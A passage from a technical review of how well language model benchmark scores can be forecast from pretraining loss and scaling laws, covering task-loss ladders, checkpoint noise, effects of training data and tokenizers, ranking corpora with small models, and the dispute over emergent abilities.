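Their main result is an error within 2 points on four tasks (MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa) and about 4 points on average over all eight. This is correct except for HellaSwag on the larger model, where the error was 2.1 points. Forecasts that first predicted task loss missed badly on the two ARC tests of school science, because the fitted formula predicted too high a task loss for the target models.

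Surprisingly, the general loss gave better forecasts on average. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend task loss. They argue that the tests with the most questions give the most trustworthy comparison and that C4 may resemble some of these tasks. Both points are fair, and task loss gave better forecasts on MMLU, HellaSwag, CommonsenseQA and Social IQa for both targets. But eight tasks and two targets from one family are too few to show which loss works better.

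The same ladder then predicted the task scores of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model using less than half a percent of that model's compute. The errors were larger overall but stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa.

All these results come from scoring each option of a multiple-choice question by the loss on its full text. Most published scores use a different format, in which the model sees all the options and picks a letter. The ladder didn't help there, because models this small guess at random. As the two target models trained, their accuracy in the letter format jumped on every task at about the same time. Bhagia and colleagues could forecast final MMLU scores in this format to within half a point, but only by using the target models' own checkpoints from after the jump. They had to train the 7-billion model about halfway and the 13-billion model a quarter of the way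 to get those checkpoints, which defeats much of the purpose of forecasting from smaller models.

### Forecasting from compute alone

Outsiders can often estimate a model's training compute when its developer has not published a loss, and could forecast from that, but models trained with the same compute can have different losses. By the refitted DeepMind formula of Besiroglu and colleagues, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and one with 7 billion trained on 14 trillion take the same compute, but their losses are 1.97 and 2.03. On the invented curve above, that gap corresponds to about 4 points of error. When Bhagia and colleagues replaced size and data with compute alone, the formula fitted the ladder models worse on every task.

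*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), by the research organisation Epoch AI, forecasts benchmark scores from a quantity it calls scaled compute. Epoch AI collected results for 36 models of 11 architectures, spanning a factor of about 100,000 in compute. For each model, it estimated the loss from the model's size and amount of training data, then calculated how much compute a model with the best balance of the two would need to reach that loss. The forecasts therefore rely on estimated losses rather than measured ones, and they ignore differences in training text.

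To test such forecasts, Epoch AI hid the results of the strongest models, fitted an S-shaped curve to the rest, and compared the curve with the hidden scores. For overall scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, forecasts over a tenfold increase in scaled compute missed by 6 points on average. This error is larger than the averages Gadre and colleagues reported, but the test covered models from many developers instead of models trained with one controlled recipe. Errors grew as the forecasts extended over larger increases in compute. Forecasts failed when all the models used for fitting scored low, because their scores didn't yet include the steep part of the curve. Individual tasks were again harder to forecast than overall scores. More than half had errors below 10 percent, but a minority had much larger ones.

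When Bhagia and colleagues combined their two formulas into one that predicted accuracy directly from model size and data, without first estimating loss, the average error exceeded 30 points. For CommonsenseQA, the fitted formula didn't vary with model size. But the direct forecasts in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics* suggest that skipping the loss estimate can work with a different design.

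### Smooth curves on 18 of 46 tasks

The 2025 reanalysis by Lourie and colleagues went back to the 46 tasks of Gadre and colleagues and looked at each one separately. On only 18 of them, the 39 percent already mentioned, did performance follow a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They sorted the remaining 28 into five kinds of irregular behaviour:

| Category | What happens as the loss falls | Effect on a forecast from small models |
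| --- | --- | --- |
| Inverse | Scores get worse | The fit extends the decline and misses any recovery |
| Non-monotonic | Scores change direction | The answer depends on which side of the turn the small models lie |
| Noisy | Scores improve, with wide scatter | Right direction, large error |
| Trendless | Scores show no clear pattern | There is nothing to extend |
| Breakthrough | Scores stay flat, then climb steeply | Models from the flat part suggest no progress at all |

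Some of the 17 tasks that gave such good averages still have irregular curves. Lourie and colleagues class one of them, CommonsenseQA, as non-monotonic. Gadre and colleagues themselves noticed that the error on another, a set of computer science problems from BIG-Bench, behaves like a step function.

To check whether the 39 percent describes the tasks or the way people test them, Lourie and colleagues compared the first study's data with a second study, by Ian Magnusson and colleagues (2025), which shares ten tasks with it. They took 200 checkpoints of models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters from the second study and measured every model's loss on the same C4 text.

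Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, reversed direction in the data of Gadre and colleagues but followed a clean curve in the newer data. The two studies differ in architecture, prompts and number of worked examples, and the older one offered fewer answer options per question. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a visible trend in the older study but none in the newer one. MMLU scores improved in both, but the shape of the curve and the amount of scatter differed. The choice of held-out text also matters, since it can reverse which of two training corpora looks better.

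Part of the irregularity comes from the tests. For Social IQa, the evaluation software that Gadre and colleagues used had wrong answers marked as correct, a mistake its developers fixed in a later version. Two of the BIG-Bench tasks have only 32 questions each, so one answer changes the score by about 3 percentage points.

The 39 percent figure therefore comes from one collection of mostly small models and one software package, and I would not use it as a success rate for frontier models. It does show that a forecaster can't assume a smooth curve for a task just because someone else found one.

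### Noise between neighbouring checkpoints

A forecast needs a score for each small model, and that score depends on when training stopped. In *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025) tested seven models from the Japanese LLM-jp project, with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, on nine categories of task. All seven trained on the same mixture of Japanese, English and code, about 2.1 trillion tokens in total. The researchers tested 523 to 1,017 saved checkpoints of each model, usually a thousand training steps apart.

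Scores rose over the long run, but in every category except translation they kept jumping up and down from one checkpoint to the next. Many individual questions flipped between right and wrong until late in training. Over the last fifth of the 13-billion-parameter model's checkpoints, the standard deviation of scores was 2.9 points for multiple-choice questions, 2.1 for school and professional exams and 0.5 for mathematical word problems. For the overall score it was 0.6, because jumps in separate categories partly cancel, which is one reason averages are easier to forecast. Larger models' scores were not reliably steadier.

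Jumps of this size greatly affect an extrapolated curve. In the invented example, the formula passed through the three measured points forecasts an error of 20.6 percent at a loss of 2.0. If the model with a loss of 2.4 had got 42.3 percent wrong instead of 41.3 because of when it was tested, the forecast would be 15.7 percent, and if it had got 40.3 percent wrong, the forecast would be 24.2 percent. The effect is smaller with more than three models, but it does not vanish.

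Bhagia and colleagues proposed treating noise in a task's loss as a warning that the forecast may be wrong. They measured how much the task loss varied over the last ten checkpoints of their largest ladder model, and compared this with the error of their loss-to-accuracy curve on the 7-billion-parameter target model. Across ten tasks the correlation was 0.82. Nearly all of it comes from WinoGrande, a pronoun test, which had both the noisiest loss and by far the largest error. Without WinoGrande, the correlation recomputed from their published figures is about 0.3. Noise is still a reason to distrust a forecast, but tasks with little of it may also be hard to forecast.

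The noise is fairly easy to reduce. Bhagia and colleagues smoothed losses and scores over five neighbouring checkpoints before fitting. Nishida and colleagues averaged the parameters of up to 20 consecutive checkpoints into a single model, which made the scores steadier in most categories and usually raised them a little.

### Can better methods rescue the forecasts?

Lourie and colleagues say the failures may be due more to current practice than to a fundamental limit. They draw a comparison with training neural networks, which was notoriously difficult until researchers learned how to set it up. Possible remedies are better metrics, a wider range of losses and more careful tuning of the small models.

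Changing the metric helps on some tasks, but Lourie and colleagues cite work in which other breakthroughs remained after the change. A better metric must also be one that can be forecast from small models. Because task loss ignores the wrong options, Bhagia and colleagues tried the negative logarithm of the correct option's share of the probability given to all the options. This measure tracked accuracy more closely than task loss did, but the complete forecasts got worse, missing on MMLU by about 10 points instead of less than 1. The measure varies so little that a tiny error in its forecast value becomes a large error in accuracy. On PIQA, which has two options per question, it is 0.69 for a model that guesses and 0.65 for one that gets 83 percent right.

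There is better evidence that forecasts improve when they are fitted to a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues attribute the missing trend on BoolQ to the narrow range of losses in the newer study. When Bhagia and colleagues cut their ladder of small models from 3.2 to 0.1 percent of the 7-billion-parameter model's compute, the forecast error on MMLU rose from 1.3 to about 12 percent of the actual score. Adding larger models to the ladder helped more than training the small ones for longer.

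Tuning matters because a badly configured small model has a higher loss than its size and data would predict, which distorts the curve used to forecast loss. Gadre and colleagues tried 435 configurations to find four good small ones. Models trained on only 5 tokens per parameter still deviated from the trend, perhaps because nobody had tuned them for such short runs. This kind of search takes a lot of compute, and it corrects the loss forecast but doesn't help with tasks whose scores reverse direction or stay at chance.

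Lourie and colleagues advise forecasters to plot the curve for every task in their own setting and run the usual statistical checks on the fit. The most direct check is the back-test that Epoch AI used. It leaves out the largest model in a ladder of small models, uses the others to forecast that model's scores, and compares the forecasts with the actual scores to find the tasks where they are wrong. Anyone with a ladder can run this test without training more models.

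## What changes when the training data or the tokenizer differs?

Forecasts from a ladder of small models apply only to the corpus those models were trained on. Developers constantly change the corpus, for example by adding code, filtering out poor pages or mixing in mathematics, and they sometimes change the tokenizer too. Training a new ladder after every change takes a lot of compute, so it helps to know which changes alter the relation between loss and task performance.

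### A formula that links two losses

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, 88 on each of six corpora. The corpora included general web pages (FineWeb), mathematical text (Proof Pile 2) and pure code (StarCoder). When they plotted one loss against another, the points lay near a curve that they call a shifted power law:

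L_y ≈ K·(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y.

L_x is the loss on text x, and L_y is the loss on y, which is another text or a task. E_x and E_y are the floors of these losses, like e in DeepMind's formula. The bracket is the part of the loss on x that more training can still remove. K is a fitted constant that scales it, and κ (kappa) is a fitted exponent that sets how curved the relationship is.

A loss-to-loss curve of this kind can relate one model's losses on two texts, which shows how far learning from one carries over to the other. It can also relate the losses of pairs of models that have the same size and number of training tokens but were trained on different corpora.

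The exponent determines whether progress on y speeds up or slows down as the loss on x falls. The table uses invented values, with E_x = 2, E_y = 1 and K = 1.

| Loss on x | Loss on y, κ = 0.5 | Loss on y, κ = 1 | Loss on y, κ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2.75 | 1.87 | 1.75 | 1.56 |
| 2.50 | 1.71 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 2.25 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.06 |

With κ = 0.5, the first cut of 0.25 in the loss on x lowers the loss on y by 0.13, and the last lowers it by 0.21. With κ = 2, the first cut lowers it by 0.44 and the last by 0.19.

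Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that models trained on web text with little or no code had κ above 1 when tested on code, so further progress on English brought less and less progress on code. They found that κ was usually below 1 for multiple-choice tasks such as HellaSwag, with performance measured as task loss, and suggest that such tasks may resemble rare parts of the training text, which a model fits only when it is large or late in training. That guess is consistent with the earlier argument that a rare skill barely affects the average loss.

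For pairs of models trained on different corpora, κ stayed between 0.88 and 1.13, while K ranged from 0.55 to 1.72. If the loss on one corpus always rises and falls with the loss on another, the same model size gives the lowest loss on both for a fixed compute budget. A developer who has found the best balance of parameters and tokens on one corpus can then reuse it on the other. Brandfonbrener and colleagues say this holds roughly for their six corpora and may fail for others.

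The curves also reduce the number of training runs needed to fit a scaling law for a new corpus. With 88 models trained on an old corpus and only 8 on a new one, the researchers used the curves to convert the old scaling law into one for the new corpus. The converted law explained 98.6 to 99.1 percent of the variation in loss among all 88 models they had trained on the new corpus. A law fitted to the 8 new runs alone explained between 45 and 97.5 percent, depending on the corpus.

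The advantage was smaller for individual tasks. Brandfonbrener and colleagues forecast the task loss of models with 3.3 billion parameters, which used 20 times the compute of the largest runs used for fitting. Their best method was off by 1.2 percent on HellaSwag and 10.2 percent on ARC-Easy. On the science and mathematics part of MMLU, extending the trend of task loss against compute on the new corpus did slightly better than either of their methods. They expect the formula's failures to come mostly from bad estimates of the floors.

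### Data moves the curve, and architecture barely does

Brandfonbrener and colleagues used one architecture and one training recipe, so they could not tell whether the data or the recipe determines the curve. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, separated the two by changing one factor at a time, using more than 6,000 checkpoints.

They trained transformers and Mamba models from scratch, with 59 to 420 million parameters. The transformers were built like Meta's Llama 3. Mamba is a state-space model, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at earlier tokens. The training texts were C4, FineWeb-Edu and a version of The Pile (a mixed public corpus) without its copyrighted parts. They added public GPT, Llama and Mamba models with up to 20 billion parameters. For every checkpoint they measured the loss on held-out text from five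 corpora and the task loss on nine multiple-choice tests. The new checkpoints would fall on the old curve unless the change of setup mattered.

The training data had by far the largest effect. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the area between the fitted curves, in bits per byte, over losses from 0 to 2. Changing the data produced an area of 0.22, compared with 0.02 each for architecture, model size, context length and optimizer settings, and 0.01 for the tokenizer. An area of 0.22 is an average gap of 0.11 bits per byte. That average includes losses near zero, which no model reaches on ordinary text, so the ratio between the factors is more informative than the size of the gap. Even removing duplicate documents from The Pile shifted the curve slightly.

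Their comparison of six individual models, shown below, illustrates the shift. Each model had about 420 million parameters and was trained on about 8 billion tokens. The figures are losses, so lower is better.

| Training text | Model | Held-out text, average of 5 corpora | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy | MMLU | Average of 5 tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 3.02 | 3.96 | 5.73 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
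| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.01 | 3.94 | 5.27 | 2.14 | 3.88 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 2.95 | 3.76 | 6.25 | 5.33 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 6.34 | 5.04 | 4.75 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 3.26 | 4.18 | 5.96 | 4.46 | 4.68 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 3.23 | 4.14 | 6.07 | 4.51 | 4.70 |

(The last column also includes ARC-Challenge.)

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and on C4 had the same average loss on held-out text, 3.58, but their average task losses were 4.04 and 4.78. Most of that gap comes from MMLU, where the FineWeb-Edu model, trained on educational pages, did far better. The C4 model was slightly ahead on HellaSwag and PIQA. The Pile gave the lowest average loss on held-out text, but its average task loss was worse than FineWeb-Edu's, and its results on HellaSwag and PIQA were the worst of any corpus.

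Llama and Mamba models trained on the same text mostly had similar task losses. But on ARC-Easy, the losses of the two models trained on FineWeb-Edu differed by 0.46, even though both had a loss of 2.90 on held-out FineWeb-Edu text.

This is strong evidence about task loss and weaker evidence about accuracy. Mamba's accuracy on ARC-Challenge was never better than guessing, yet its task loss followed the formula as well there as on any other test. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried only common training settings, and dropped the runs with the Adam optimizer because most of them failed to converge. They cite a method that grows a model's depth during training and changes how perplexity translates into accuracy, so the training recipe can matter when it is unusual enough.

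### Tokenizers and the trouble with loss per token

The tokenizer's effect is small only when loss is measured in bits per byte. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared a tokenizer with a 128,000-token vocabulary to GPT-2's 50,257-token one, and the curves for models trained on the same text nearly coincided.

Suppose two models compress web text to 0.80 bits per byte and code to 0.60, so neither is better at either. One uses a tokenizer that averages 4.0 bytes per token on web text and 3.0 on code, and the other's averages 4.6 and 3.1. In raw loss per token, the results would be:

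| | Web text (nats per token) | Code (nats per token) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shorter tokens | 2.22 | 1.25 |
| Longer tokens | 2.55 | 1.29 |

The model with longer tokens now looks 0.33 nats worse on web text, many times the gain from doubling Chinchilla's parameters. The whole difference comes from how many tokens each tokenizer splits web text and code into. This would also distort a plot of code loss against web loss. The same model would seem remarkably good at code given its poor web loss, and a reader might conclude that its tokenizer helps skills transfer from English to code.

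Even with loss measured in bits per byte, some public models lay clearly off the curves of Mayilvahanan and colleagues' own models. The FineWeb team had trained these 1.7-billion-parameter models to compare corpora. One known difference is weight tying, in which a model uses the same table of numbers to read tokens in and to predict the next one. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause but did not test it. Their result therefore supports comparing models across tokenizers when the training text and the rest of the setup match, but it is weaker evidence for comparisons that include models somebody else trained.

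### The choice of held-out text can reverse a comparison

Models trained on different corpora need a common text on which to measure the loss, and there is no clear rule for choosing it. Lourie and colleagues showed how much this choice matters in a 2025 reanalysis of models that Gadre and colleagues had trained on C4 and on RedPajama. They measured each model's loss twice, once on C4 web pages and once on code in 100 programming languages.

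On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation about a passage, models trained on RedPajama reached a given score at a higher loss on C4 than models trained on C4 did, which made RedPajama look better. When the same scores were plotted against loss on code, C4 looked better. On HellaSwag, the two training corpora gave the same curve against loss on C4, but C4 looked far better against loss on code.

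Both plots showed the same models and scores, with only the horizontal axis changed. A likely explanation is that RedPajama contains a good deal of code and C4 very little, so a model trained on C4 must be much larger than one trained on RedPajama to reach the same loss on code. Larger models score higher on questions of all kinds, so comparing the two at equal loss on code favours C4.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated their comparisons with C4 instead of FineWeb-Edu as the common held-out text, and changing the training data still moved the curves substantially. The training data therefore matter with either held-out text, though both texts are collections of web pages. Which training corpus is better may still depend on the held-out text.

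A developer usually wants to know which corpus gives better results for the same compute, and a plot of scores against loss doesn't show that. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Capability Salience Vector*. They trained two series of models with the architecture of InternLM2.5, a model from Shanghai AI Laboratory, on the same sources of web text, code and mathematics mixed in different proportions. Models trained with equal compute scored differently on tasks including HellaSwag and BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult reasoning problems.

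### When the task is far from the pretraining text

Larger mismatches between training text and task can eliminate the relationship between loss and performance. In an early example from 2024, Berivan Isik and colleagues pretrained models on different text and then fine-tuned them to translate. According to Ge and colleagues, the choice of pretraining text significantly changed how translation improved with scale. When the pretraining text differed greatly from the task, adding more of it did not reliably improve translation.

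Sagawa and Kojima (2026) give a more extreme example in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* Their models read molecules written as strings of characters and learn by filling in hidden characters. Chemists use such models to predict properties of molecules, such as whether a compound acts against HIV. Sagawa and Kojima trained models with up to 204 million parameters on up to 42.4 billion tokens and tested them on 36 prediction tasks.

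The pretraining loss fell steadily with model size, data and training time. Larger models also tended to predict properties better. More data helped up to about 2.7 billion tokens, after which the gains shrank and performance sometimes fell. Longer training helped least. In a run of four passes through the data, task performance peaked before the end of the first pass, while the loss kept improving. When Sagawa and Kojima froze the model and trained only a linear predictor on its internal representations, checkpoints with lower loss tended to give worse predictions on 26 of the 36 tasks.

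The models' loss also fell on the molecules in the test sets, so unfamiliar text cannot explain the failure. The property a chemist wants to know is not part of the string. Lower loss on an answer normally means a higher probability of giving it, but a model that fills in the characters of a molecule assigns no probability to "acts against HIV", however well it predicts them. Chemical models also predict hidden tokens instead of the next one, unlike ordinary language models, and most of the evidence on longer training comes from a single model of 4.9 million parameters. This is an extreme case of loss failing as a predictor and shouldn't be read as typical of language models.

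### Ranking corpora with small models

Since loss can't be trusted to compare corpora, a developer can train small models on each candidate and compare their benchmark scores. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested how often this picks the right corpus. They trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds each. Some corpora came from different sources, and others were versions of one source that had been filtered, mixed or deduplicated differently. Every model was meant to train on 100 tokens per parameter, but they stopped most of the repeat runs early.

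The study ranked 25 corpora by the average accuracy of the billion-parameter models on ten multiple-choice tests, treated that ranking as correct, and counted how many of the 300 pairs of corpora a small model put in the same order. Random guessing would get half the pairs right. Models with 150 million parameters, which take about 2 percent of the compute of the largest, got about 80 percent right. Eight methods that fitted scaling laws to several small sizes did no better for the same compute.

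Extrapolation surprisingly added nothing, even though a ranking made at one model size must fail whenever one corpus overtakes another at a larger size. Magnusson and colleagues often saw the trends cross, but they found it hard to separate true crossings from noise. On most tasks, the scores of billion-parameter models trained on the same corpus with different seeds could have a standard deviation of up to 2 points, so corpora closer together than that have no reliable order to predict from small models.

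The individual tests varied greatly:

| Tests | How well small models ranked corpora |
| --- | --- |
| ARC-Easy | Consistently, even with 100,000 times less compute than the largest models |
| HellaSwag, Social IQa, WinoGrande | Hardly at all until compute passed a threshold, then steadily better |
| BoolQ | No better than trivially, except with checkpoints of the largest models themselves |
| HumanEval and MBPP (short programming problems) | Near chance by accuracy, about 80 percent by the probability of the correct answer |
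| Two mathematics tests | Near chance by either measure |

The programming result comes from measuring the probability that a small model gives to a correct program, instead of its accuracy. Small models almost never write a working program, so their accuracies are all close to zero, but these probabilities still differ from corpus to corpus. Using such probabilities, Magnusson and colleagues got more than 80 percent of pairs right on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and the two programming tests with 0.01 percent of the compute, about what a model with 10 million parameters takes. As the small model approaches the size of the target, accuracy becomes the better predictor.

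In 2026, Lourie and colleagues were more pessimistic, writing that small experiments have limited ability to predict large-scale outcomes when the data change. Both positions can be right, since ranking two corpora is much easier than forecasting either one's score. The 80 percent success rate also comes from experiments whose largest model had 1 billion parameters, so they don't show whether rankings made at 150 million parameters would hold for a model hundreds of times larger.

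### Several losses instead of one

Another remedy still predicts from loss but measures it separately on several kinds of text. In *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) forecast a loss for each domain of the training mixture and feed these losses into a small neural network that predicts the task score. They fitted the method to a series of small models and one model with 3 billion parameters trained on a single mixture. It then forecast the scores of models with 3 and 7 billion parameters trained on other mixtures to within 10 percent on most benchmarks. An error of that size is still large for choosing between two mixtures whose scores differ by a few points.

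Measuring loss on several kinds of text removes the cause of the reversal on CoQA. A small model trained on RedPajama and a large one trained on C4 may have the same loss on code but different losses on web text, so using both losses distinguishes them. The Mamba models in the table above are a small example. Their losses on held-out C4 text were 3.17 when trained on C4, 3.66 when trained on FineWeb-Edu and 3.70 when trained on The Pile, and they rank in the same order on HellaSwag and PIQA. The model with the lowest loss on FineWeb-Edu text did best on MMLU and ARC-Easy. The average of the five losses predicted none of these results, though three corpora are far too few to establish a rule.

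Ge and colleagues go further and weight individual tokens. A small scoring layer attached to a language model gives each token of a validation text a weight for a particular benchmark. An S-shaped curve then predicts a model's accuracy on that benchmark from the weighted sum of its token losses. They find the weights by alternately fitting the curve to the known scores of other models and adjusting the weights to reduce the remaining error. They report mean squared errors of around 0.001 on six benchmarks, or about 3 points of accuracy. The validation text was only 550 examples, drawn largely from the benchmarks themselves, so the method is closer to forecasting from task loss than from pretraining loss.

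### Are domain losses a capability space?

A model's losses on web text, code and mathematics are much like the capability dimensions of Ruan and colleagues, because both describe a model with several numbers that should mean the same thing for models trained on different corpora.

The shifted power law implies that, for models trained on one corpus, each domain loss is a function of any other, so the models all lie along a single curve in this space. One number is then enough to locate a model, which would explain why a single loss works so well when the corpus is fixed. On this reading, scale moves a model along its curve, but each corpus has its own curve, so locating models trained on different corpora takes additional dimensions.

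A space built from losses still differs from one built from benchmark scores. Researchers have to choose the domains in advance, and the space will lack any skill that none of the chosen texts exercises, such as predicting a molecule's properties. Domain losses are available during pretraining, but outsiders can seldom compute them for closed models.

The domain losses of public models also tend to fall together as models grow, so a predictor needs models trained on clearly different mixtures of data to learn what each loss contributes. Ge and colleagues' weighted loss combines the two approaches by summing token losses with weights that come from benchmark scores. A direct test would compare how well coordinates based on domain losses and coordinates based on benchmark scores predict held-out benchmarks for the same models.

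## Do some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a threshold?

Predicting a large model's score by extending the curve from small models works only if the small models' scores have already begun to rise, and on some tasks they haven't. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, recount a well-known case from Deep Ganguli and colleagues (2022). On three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 percent of the sums right and one with 13 billion got 8 percent, but one with 175 billion got 80 percent. Test loss, by contrast, falls smoothly as models grow.

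In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues gave such abilities their usual name, emergent. They defined an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They said that scores stay near random until scale passes a critical point and then rise well above random, so extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted the rise. They listed 137 examples.

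Whether an ability counts as emergent depends on which models someone has tested. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that a researcher who had tested only sufficiently large models would find every ability already present and could not call any of them emergent. The larger dispute is whether a sudden rise in scores reflects a sudden change in the model or results from how the test is scored. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents this as contested.

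### Can scoring alone create a jump?

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied to Wei and colleagues in 2023 that all-or-nothing scoring creates most of the jumps. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long, the grader accepts it only if all ten are right, and the model has the same independent chance of getting each token right.

| Chance of getting each token right | Tokens right, on average | Loss on the whole answer (nats) | Answers entirely right |
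| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 6.93 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 1.05 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.10 | 90% |

The score in the last column is the per-token chance raised to the tenth power. The per-token chance rises mostly between the first two rows, but the score rises mostly between the last two.

A small test can also hide weak performance. A model with a success rate of 0.1 percent has about a 90 percent chance of getting all 100 questions wrong and scoring zero. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo generated more arithmetic questions for models of the GPT-3 family and found accuracy above chance even for the smaller ones. The performance curves also became smoother when they scored answers by the number of tokens that had to be changed to correct them.

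Berti and colleagues aren't persuaded. They point out that a model that answers 4237 + 5487 with 2724 instead of 9724 may have only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. They also note that the plots with extra test questions use a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from 10 to nearly 100 percent look modest. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo counted a task as emergent only if the range of its scores was over 100 times the median step from one model to the next. Scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would not count, because their ratio is 8.5.

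The ten-token example also assumes that every token is equally hard. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), Daniels, Davis and colleagues trained a small transformer on interleaved sequences of numbers, each marked with a label. When a label showed that an earlier sequence was resuming, the model had to recall that sequence and continue it. The model learned to predict the second item after the label much earlier in training than the first. Checkpoints of the public OLMo model showed a similar gap on a translation task.

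Suppose a model gets nine of the ten tokens right 99 percent of the time each, but the first only 1 percent of the time. It answers 0.9 percent of questions correctly. If its chance on the first token rises to 90 percent, it answers 82 percent correctly, while its average accuracy per token rises only from 89 to 98 percent. The partial-credit curve looks smooth because it averages the large gain on the first token with nine tokens that did not change.

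Some jumps also remain after a change of metric. Wei and colleagues had already found that task loss usually improves smoothly where accuracy jumps, but on a few tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, even scores that give partial credit rose sharply. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a small model's output, such as word length, jumped at the same time during training.

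### The bend at a loss of 2.2

Du and colleagues moved the dispute from scale to loss. In their definition, an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it:

score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise.

L is the pretraining loss, η is the threshold, and f rises as L falls. For a fixed amount of training data, loss falls as models grow, so only models above a certain size get below η.

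For MMLU, C-Eval, GSM8K and its Chinese version, η, the loss at which scores rose above chance, is about 2.2. To test whether the bend came from using accuracy as the metric, the researchers rescored the checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. One of these, the probability that the model gave the correct option, also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2.

The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. The Brier score fell well before the bend, but Du and colleagues show that it can fall without any progress on the task. On four-option questions, a model that always puts all its probability on option A is right a quarter of the time and has an average score of 1.5. If it instead gives every option 0.25, its score falls to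 0.75, even though it has learned nothing about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 is better than guessing, and the models didn't get there until the loss passed the threshold.

This is good evidence that accuracy alone didn't create the bend on the two exam benchmarks. Du and colleagues didn't run the same check on the word problems, where the grader accepts only exact answers, so the ten-token effect could still explain part of the bend there. The evidence also comes only from the three large training runs.

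The threshold of 2.2 is specific to one mixture of English and Chinese text and one tokenizer with a vocabulary of about 65,000. With tokens 10 percent longer, the same threshold would be about 2.4. Du and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest measuring all models on a public text and correcting for vocabulary size.

It is unclear why four such different tasks would share a threshold. For the two exam benchmarks, one possible explanation is the format, since Bhagia and colleagues found that accuracy jumped on every task at about the same time when models had to answer with a letter. But Du and colleagues found that performance on RACE, which has a similar format, improved steadily from the start, and they attribute the difference to how hard the tasks are.

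Gu and colleagues (2025), as described by Berti and colleagues, offer a general explanation for thresholds. They mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. Below a certain share of biographies, the models memorised almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. Above that share, both validation loss and accuracy improved abruptly. They argue that a model has limited capacity and training uses it wherever it lowers the total loss most, so rare facts get none until the model is large enough. The minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact falls in proportion to 1/M^(α+1), where M is the model's size and α is the exponent with which loss on web text falls as models grow. If α is 0.35, a model twice as large can learn facts about 2.5 times rarer.

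Reaching a given loss may not be enough for an ability to appear. Berti and colleagues also report an experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025), who trained Llama-2 7B further, one version on Basque alone and the other on Basque mixed with 20 percent English. Both ended with almost the same perplexity on Basque text, but the mixed version's accuracy jumped by eight points partway through training, while the Basque-only version's never jumped. The Basque-only version had lost most of its ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Because the training mixtures differed, the result is also consistent with each corpus having its own curve relating loss to accuracy.

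### How multiple-choice scoring hides steady progress

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They found that each step in the calculation from log-probabilities to accuracy weakened the relationship between performance and scale, and they traced this to the comparison between the correct option and a few specific wrong ones.

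The table shows one invented question put to four models of increasing size.

| Model | Probability of correct option | Probability of strongest wrong option | Task loss | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest | 0.10 | 0.12 | 2.30 | Wrong |
| Second | 0.16 | 0.15 | 1.83 | Right |
| Third | 0.22 | 0.25 | 1.51 | Wrong |
| Largest | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.20 | Right |

Task loss falls at every step, but the answer goes from wrong to right and back to wrong. Forecasting the answer also requires forecasting the probability of the strongest wrong option, which fluctuates with scale. Accuracy over a whole benchmark rises gradually if the right option becomes more probable than the wrong ones at different model sizes on different questions, and jumps if this happens at about the same size on most questions.

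Du and colleagues cite evidence that weakens a common argument against emergence, that the probability of the correct option improves smoothly. In earlier work by Mengzhou Xia and colleagues, the perplexity of the correct options fell smoothly on nearly all of the BIG-Bench tasks, but the perplexity of the wrong options fell too, and the two diverged only near the end of training. Until then, the models were getting better at predicting any plausible option but not at choosing between them.

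### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

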